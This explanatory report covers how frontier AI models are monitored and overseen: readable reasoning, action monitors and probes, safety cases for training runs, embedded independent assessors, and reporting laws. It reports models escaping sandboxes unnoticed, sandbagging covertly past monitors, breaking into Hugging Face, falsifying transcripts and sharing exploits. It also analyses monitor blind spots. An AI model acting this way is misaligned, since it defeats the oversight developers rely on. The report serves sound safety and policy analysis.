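Developers who refuse to grade the reasoning may also give up some safety. In *process supervision*, a developer rewards a model for each sound step as well as for the final answer, which could make its work more reliable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, acknowledges that future research may favour this method even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

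*Chain of Thought Monitorability* had authors from several rival developers, an early sign that these companies could agree on the value of readable reasoning. It is harder for them to agree on how much to give up for it, because a developer bears any loss of efficiency alone, while everyone benefits if dangerous behaviour comes to light. Korbak therefore called on frontier companies to commit jointly not to train models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. Mowshowitz welcomes this but considers it too vague to serve as an example to others, and wants the company to name the limit.

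### Whether other signals can take its place

Actions are the most obvious substitute for written reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors given actions did significantly better than those given only the reasoning. When a sensitive monitor designed for the test was given both, Astra almost never completed the sabotage undetected. The company's production system was less reliable. Astra sometimes avoided its highest-priority alert, which pages the security team.

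UK AISI's results for monitors that see only actions are more worrying. According to 凤凰网科技, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in undetected escapes (0.36 × 0.45). The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but the test shows that action monitors can miss short, simple violations, which also need the least written reasoning.

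Actions reveal even less when a model does a task badly on purpose, because a deliberate error looks the same as an honest mistake. A model could use this tactic, called *sandbagging*, to appear less dangerous in a safety test. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model, even though it could also see the answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

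The activation probes that OpenAI and Anthropic already use as a first layer could in principle help, because they do not depend on what the model writes. Goodfire's probes caught cheating that monitors reading the reasoning had missed. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering using activations more widely to make up for the decline.

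But a probe detects only what its designers trained it to recognise. To build one for sandbagging, they need examples of sandbagging. If they produce these by instructing a model to perform badly, its activations may differ from those of a model that does so for its own reasons. Written reasoning can reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. It can also show investigators what an agent was trying to achieve, whereas a probe gives them only a score.

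Some researchers expect methods that read a model's internals to improve quickly. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year these methods would be at least as good as reading the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt doubted that strong methods would arrive so soon, and added that the prediction could also come true if written reasoning became nearly worthless.

According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. The institute's primer notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. Developers can reduce the risk by combining methods, but only if the methods fail on different cases. A short violation that needs no written reasoning and involves only ordinary-looking actions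 could get past two of the three main methods, leaving only the probe to detect it.

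## Monitoring as evidence in a safety case for training

A developer that combines several kinds of monitor still has to decide whether they make a training run safe enough to begin. Engineers in other dangerous industries base such decisions on a safety case. Since about 2024, AI researchers have been working out how to write one for a frontier model.

### Where safety cases come from

For a long time, making a power station or a chemical plant safe mainly meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine how their own systems might fail (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). A safety case requires the company to examine this and argue that its particular system is safe enough. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Britain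 formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). It later spread to aviation, defence, self-driving cars, healthcare and the management of high-rise buildings.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence, and sketch one for an imaginary AI model. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million a year. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. In this example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors for misuse and reports it to staff. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, each stating that the model lacks some dangerous ability. The evidence for those claims includes test results and reports from outside experts.

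In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. For example, if a model fails 95 of 100 hacking tests, the developer still has to show that real attacks are at least as hard as the tests and that a skilled user could not get better results from the same model.

The sketch relies on the model being too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI can't argue this about Astra, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue that the safeguards would hold or that the model would not try to cause harm. OpenAI accepts that researchers cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm, as 日本時事新聞 reported in November. During training, the company therefore depends mainly on containment and monitoring, and the safety case has to show that both work.

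### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during the company's second pause in training, sets out how such a case might look. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but conceded that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

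*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the technical, operational and investigative parts of the guidelines. The technical part starts with training. People and automated systems review the training data and adjust the graders, and AI agents look for and repair tasks that reward cheating. Developers also track *metagaming*, where a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

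To contain agents, developers add several layers of security to the sandboxes and the computers that run them, and keep attacking both to find weaknesses. They also store records of every agent in training, evaluation and internal deployment in a form that nobody can alter. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had no such records, and agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

The monitoring must have high *recall* (catch rate) on known kinds of misbehaviour. The training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline. Recall measured only on known misbehaviour doesn't show that the monitor would catch unfamiliar kinds, so the developer needs a separate argument for those, such as that a sandbox would contain the model whatever it tried.

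The operational part governs who approves a run. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a *dissent report*, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond to this report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. The developer also needs a plan to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

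The investigative part applies after a serious incident. Researchers look for the cause by removing one element of the training at a time, or by running the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it misbehaves. Employees can request the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output. The company warns affected outsiders as soon as it can and publishes its findings when the investigation ends. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so they can undo its effects.

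OpenAI had begun to put the recommendations into practice when it published them, and was still writing a framework to formalise them.

### What monitoring contributes before and after approval

Before a run, the developer uses tests of its monitors to support the claim that it would catch harmful behaviour. During the run, the same monitors help it check whether the assumptions behind the approval are still true. The table shows how this might work for four claims in an invented safety case.

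| Claim | Evidence before the run | Sign during the run that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Strong models attack the sandbox and fail to get out | An agent's message reaches an outside server |
| Monitors read every attempt that uses tools | Staff compare the list of jobs with the monitors' logs | A job has no monitoring records |
| Monitors catch most serious misbehaviour | Tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks | An audit finds misbehaviour that the monitors passed |
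| Staff can stop a run before serious harm | Timed drills | Staff take longer over a real alert than in the drills |

Earlier in 2026, monitoring revealed that an OpenAI model built for very long tasks, which had been approved for limited internal use, sometimes got around restrictions in ways the approval tests had not covered (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. It then restored limited access.

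An absence of alerts is evidence only about monitored activity. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards over the previous several weeks. But a week before that statement, agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, and no reasoning monitor was running on those tests.

An absence of alerts is also stronger evidence when the monitors' catch rate is higher. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a run has a serious problem. If the monitors would detect the problem 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, so the developer has learned very little. Newer models are getting harder to monitor, so a catch rate measured on last year's model may be too high for this year's. OpenAI now assesses monitorability both during training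 and before release.

### How much harm gets past a monitor

The share of harmful acts that a monitor misses is:

share missed = 1 − (share of harmful acts that happen where the monitor runs × catch rate)

Suppose a safety case reports coverage of 99.9% and a catch rate of 80%. If harmful acts are spread evenly over everything the agents do, the monitor misses 1 − 0.999 × 0.8, or about 20%, of them. Almost all of these misses come from the monitor's errors, and the gap in coverage adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

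If 10% of harmful acts happen in the 0.1% of activity that no monitor reads, the share missed rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, even though the coverage and catch rate in the safety case are unchanged. Harm would have to be 100 times as common in the unmonitored work as in the work overall, which is quite possible if the unmonitored work consists of hacking tests with the safeguards switched off, as it did at OpenAI in July.

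Because OpenAI had monitored mainly what it considered riskiest, the quality of its coverage depended on how well it had judged where harm would occur. A safety case should state that judgement as an assumption and give evidence for it. The most reliable evidence is a complete list of the places where a capable model can use tools, with the monitoring coverage for each.

### Ten attempts and one blind spot

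A monitor that misses one harmful act in five can still be useful if a model has to misbehave repeatedly to do serious damage. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that ten attempts all do so is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. At the higher miss rate of 28%, the chance is about three in a million, so in either case the developer would almost certainly notice something.

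This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, meaning that one miss does not make the next more likely. But a monitor may have a *blind spot*, a kind of act that it fails to detect however often the model repeats it.

The table compares three monitors that each miss 20% of harmful acts. It assumes that the model picks one kind of harmful act at random and attempts it ten times.

| How the misses arise | Chance that all ten attempts pass |
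|---|---|
| At random, separately for each attempt | about 1 in 10 million |
| The monitor never catches 5% of kinds of act, and misses others at random | about 5% |
| The monitor never catches 20% of kinds of act, and always catches the rest | 20% |

The catch rate alone cannot distinguish these three monitors, because it is 80% for all of them. Testers would have to try each kind of attack many times and report its results separately. Even then, they could miss a blind spot that none of their attacks used.

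Developers face the same problem when they combine safeguards. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful acts and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. In general:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the second monitor misses 70% of the acts that got past the first, the two together miss 14%, much closer to the 20% that each misses alone than to the 4% they would miss if their errors were independent. Two monitors built from the same company's models and trained on similar examples may well share many errors. A developer can measure the overlap by testing the second monitor on the acts that the first one missed. A later layer that reads only flagged activity, as in OpenAI's system, cannot catch acts that the earlier monitors missed.

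One event can also disable several safeguards at once. If the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandboxes in July had used the credentials they found to switch off its security sensors, they would have defeated both containment and part of the monitoring. A safety case that multiplied the two failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk.

A model's attempts may also stop being independent because it learns from earlier ones. OpenAI found that a model working over long periods can find and exploit weaknesses in an approval system. Agents can also share these discoveries, as OpenAI's did on their message board. The first blocked attempt is therefore especially valuable evidence. If the system blocks it without alerting anyone, the agent can use what it learned to try again. Treating each serious blocked attempt as an alert gives staff a chance to step in while the agent is still using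 methods that the monitor can detect.

### Noticing harm too late

A monitor's catch rate also cannot show that a developer would prevent harm, which depends on stopping the agent in time:

share prevented = share that happens where the monitor runs × catch rate × share of catches that lead to a stop in time

If monitoring covers 99.9% of activity, harm is spread evenly across that activity, and the catch rate is 80%, a developer that acts in time on half of its catches prevents about 40% of the harm, though it could truthfully claim to notice 80%.

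日本時事新聞 reported that on 20 September, during training on a search task, one of OpenAI's agents used a misconfigured network service to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. The monitor worked well, and the incident would have supported a claim that OpenAI notices when an agent reaches the internet, but not that it prevents an agent from sending data there, since the agent had already done so.

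The rule on unanswered alerts in OpenAI's guidelines would probably not have shortened the delay, because a person responded almost at once. The automatic stop that OpenAI now uses when a model reaches the internet deals with the problem more directly. The company also added independent blocks at two layers of its network, so one mistake should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

Late detection can still support claims about harms that the developer can reverse. If training rewarded cheating, for example, the developer can return to an earlier copy of the weights, but it cannot undo the theft of the weights. A safety case therefore needs to state, for each kind of harm, how long the harm would take to occur and whether the developer could reverse it.

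### Whether AI developers are using safety cases properly

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without enough of the practice behind it. Much of the argument for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in other industries, but that argument no longer applies if AI developers leave out the methods that made them work.

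Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers start their safety cases too late. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework that much later work builds on, and it focuses on the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues explain that in aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A developer that tests a finished AI model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker argument, because the tests may have missed a problem that nothing in the design rules out.

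Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some AI safety cases argue. In one template by UK AISI researchers, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Other researchers propose separate cases for stages such as pre-training, but Feakins and colleagues think this could hide problems that arise from how the stages interact. They warn of "paper safety", where a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made.

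Some of this criticism is about emphasis. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, but they also write that a safety case could inform whether to begin a training run. They add that some industries start the safety case before building anything and update it throughout the system's life. Clymer and colleagues note that their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the rigour of AI researchers' tests, but reply that treating training as a separate decision still divides a process that needs a single argument.

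OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the objection. They require a developer to look for faults in its training data and graders while it can still correct them, and to keep checking the case as the run continues. But they apply from reinforcement learning onward, after the developer has chosen the model's architecture and finished most or all of its pre-training. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider some risks before that, such as the risk of choosing an architecture that performs better but makes the chain of thought harder to read. The dispute over Astra later in the year was about that choice.

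Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue for its own training run does have a reason to favour evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and they think Greenblatt's complaint fairly describes safety cases that are done badly.

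OpenAI's dissent report could reduce this bias if employees feel free to write a critical one. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. If that is right, a dissent report without strong objections would give the senior leaders less information than it appears to.

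There is little hard evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents in any industry. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that critics think they give false assurance because good ones are difficult to write and review. A safety case for a frontier model may be even harder to review, because reviewers have to understand the model as well as the argument.

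### Safeguards before each new level of capability

OpenAI's guidelines apply to one company and one run at a time. In November 2026 the company proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first called for shared limits on AI development, with perplexity as a common measure. On 30 November Sam Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and the company followed by arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.

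Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (see also Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grow. The first check would be on monitorability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and that common rules would reduce this disadvantage.

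Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would help determine when a model has reached a threshold. Better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computation, and perplexity reflects at least part of that gain, which a limit in FLOP does not. Perplexity is also suited to checking monitorability, since models with lower perplexity tend to need less written reasoning. OpenAI has published how its own scores changed over time to encourage others to use the measure.

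Companies would need to agree on exactly how to calculate perplexity, because it is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four characters and its model has a perplexity of 8. A second model that predicts the same text equally well, but whose tokens average five characters, would have a perplexity of about 13.5 (8^(5/4)). Measuring per character would remove this difference. The companies would also need test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, because reinforcement learning can add abilities that a pre-trained model's perplexity does not reflect.

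The proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitorability check. Whether a model passes could depend almost entirely on the choice of test. In OpenAI's experiments, monitors always caught Astra's secret maths but missed most of its covert sandbagging, so the model would pass a check based on secret maths and fail one based on sandbagging.

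OpenAI's decisions have been similarly hard to assess from outside. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That wording leaves unclear how much evidence would be enough. A shared rule would need a standard that competitors could check, and the companies would have to agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause. If each developer judged its own case, the one most worried about falling behind would have the strongest reason to approve its own.

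## Independent assessors inside AI companies

An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to approve a weak safety case. But until 2026, outside reviewers mostly examined the models themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, reviewers usually sent questions to a version of the model through an API and studied its answers.

Outside tests of a model can show that it knows how to attack software or tends to cheat, but they reveal very little about monitoring. An outside tester cannot tell which of the company's agents a monitor reads, how many alerts it raised, or whether anyone acted on them. To find out, a reviewer needs to see the company's list of jobs and its alert records, and to talk to the people who were on call. For example, even a perfect outside test of the models that attacked Hugging Face would not have shown that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover its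 cybersecurity tests.

A model can do serious damage inside a company long before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers. A test of the final version comes too late to prevent such damage, and the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual.

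An *embedded assessor* works inside the company, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. A company could instead build a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders to test remotely, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the real system changes constantly as models gain new tools and permissions. Assessors would therefore struggle to confirm that the copy still matched it.

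### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the monitoring for its internal agents. In October METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks. The assessors found gaps in the coverage and reliability of the monitoring.

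The results of the Anthropic exercise are harder to interpret because the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model. Nobody monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas an agent usually does much of its planning in text that a monitor can read. METR (2026) judged that monitors covering those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that it would therefore be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors. That conclusion is probably less secure now, because newer models need to write down less of their reasoning.

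The Hugging Face investigation, in July and August, had a much tighter schedule. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The records they first received were too limited, so OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

Even in six days, the investigators could read very little. A transcript of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person more than six eight-hour days to read at 250 words a minute. Three people could therefore have finished fewer than three such transcripts in six days. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were at least that long, so the investigators left most of the analysis to an AI model.

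They also could not question the internal model behind most of the attack or directly inspect data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They depended on OpenAI to supply the evidence. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

### The arrangements announced in October and November

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

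Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

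A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower task.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Six people, ongoing; Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
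| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including what its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further test of the monitors has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

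In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts from training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

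The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in one, it could tell OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but not the public.

Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out things that an assessor would not think to look for. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees with complaints about their managers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other staff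 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to volunteer, but agrees that the company has not kept Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. That work may still make training safer, but it gives the public less independent evidence than the other three assessments.

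### Redactions and delays

An assessor with wide access may still be unable to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

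METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check METR's judgement. This matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but does not allow redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of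 the agreement.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a report would explain how to get past a monitor that is still in use. But if the company starts a new training run during the delay, the public learns of the weakness only after it has mattered. A fixed deadline, like those security researchers often set for software flaws, would reduce that risk.

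Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with only a narrow right to redact. They also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt. None of this requires a company to reveal how its monitors work. A report could give the monitoring coverage for each kind of work, the number of serious alerts and staff response times, and publishing these figures would not help anyone evade the system.

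### What Apollo will test

Apollo's pilot will examine four claims about OpenAI's models. The claims concern *subversion*, in which a model secretly undermines the controls on itself or on later models:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a record showing no subversion attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them. Apollo therefore needs to know how much the monitors cover and how often they catch subversion. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already proposed testing these separately.

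Checking the claim about training requires different evidence. OpenAI has agreed to provide versions of models saved during training, the relevant training data, and records of how staff intervened. An assessor could use these to look for mistakes like OpenAI's accidental grading of models' reasoning. An outsider with only the finished model might see that it conceals its plans, but finding out why would be much harder.

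OpenAI may find the claim about detection the hardest to support, because its monitors missed so much of Astra's covert sandbagging. Apollo could confirm that weakness or find that it matters less in ordinary work. Either result would help developers decide how far to trust a monitor that raises no alerts.

### Leaked secrets and legal trouble

Assessors with this much access could leak valuable information, deliberately or through poor security. They may overhear things unrelated to their task, and some may later work for a competitor. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

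Working on site should reduce this danger, since assessors can use the company's devices and do not need to send credentials or records over the internet. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging what assessors open, screening what they take away, and temporarily barring them from joining a competitor. An assessor under strong enough restrictions could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

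Legal exposure is harder to remove. An assessor may find that a monitor the company had publicly praised has failed, and a court can order the company to hand over the assessor's report. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites one takes on a legal risk that its more secretive competitors avoid.

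Companies and assessors can agree in advance how to handle court orders and seek protection for trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but they would also let it suppress an unfavorable report unless the assessor could at least announce the withdrawal. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the legal and reputational risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would give the public little assurance.

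### Too few assessors

Few organisations can do this work, and METR is already involved at both companies. Staff who work inside a company have less time for research and for testing models before release. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it grow. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

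Money will not solve the problem quickly if assessors lack reliable methods. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

A small team can check a great deal by sampling jobs from a complete list, much as inspectors could sample chips. But a random sample can easily miss a small, dangerous gap in monitoring. If a company has 50,000 unmonitored cyber tests and 30 million monitored sessions, a random sample of 300 has only about a 39% chance of including any of the tests. An assessor who samples each kind of work separately would find the gap on checking the first cyber test. Assessors therefore need to be free to choose where they look, which a narrow agreement may not allow.

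### Ties to the companies and to a movement

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger. They suspect these evaluators may exaggerate the risks, while others fear that evaluators close to the companies will play them down.

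Personal ties give grounds for concern about assessors' independence. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

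METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture has fewer ties to the AI safety community, but being paid by Anthropic gives it a different reason to be lenient. Using several assessors with different backgrounds and funding sources would make it less likely that they all share the same bias.

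### The comparison with banks and nuclear plants

Amodei has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that its personal ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The terms Anthropic announced a month later partly answer the objection because they give Anthropic no veto over damaging reports, but Anthropic can still decide whether to keep inviting METR.

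Some restrictions on assessors that look suspicious at AI companies are normal in other fields. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get read-only access to a bank's systems and work in a lockable room. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points within a declared site, and the country under inspection must approve each inspector, which is a precedent for OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff. Bank supervision in the United States also offers a model for handling conflicts of interest, since some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

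AI assessors differ from bank examiners and IAEA inspectors mainly in legal power. Bank examiners act for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and IAEA inspectors work under agreements between states. AI assessors get most of their access through contracts and promises, though some laws are beginning to require outside audits. An assessor who finds a dangerous gap in monitoring can warn the company and publish what the contract allows, but cannot order a training run to stop.

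Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation. Charnock and colleagues recommend that, as assessments mature, assessors should also be able to take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body.

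## What laws and bills require developers to monitor and report

An assessor inside an AI company sees only what the company has agreed to show. A law could require companies to show more, but most laws now in force require them to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and contain little about monitoring. Reporting depends on monitoring, because a company cannot report an incident it never noticed. Unless someone outside the company has a right to inspect it, the government mostly has to trust the reports.

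### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first US rule to make developers tell the government about very large training runs. Companies had to report any run above 10^26 FLOP that they had begun or planned, along with how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

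The order also covered anyone who owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so a company could have owned a cluster nearly ten times the size needed for the earlier example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP without having to report it. The order did not require companies to monitor what their models did, and it gave inspectors no right to check the reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the states took up the subject instead.

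### Who California's SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models.

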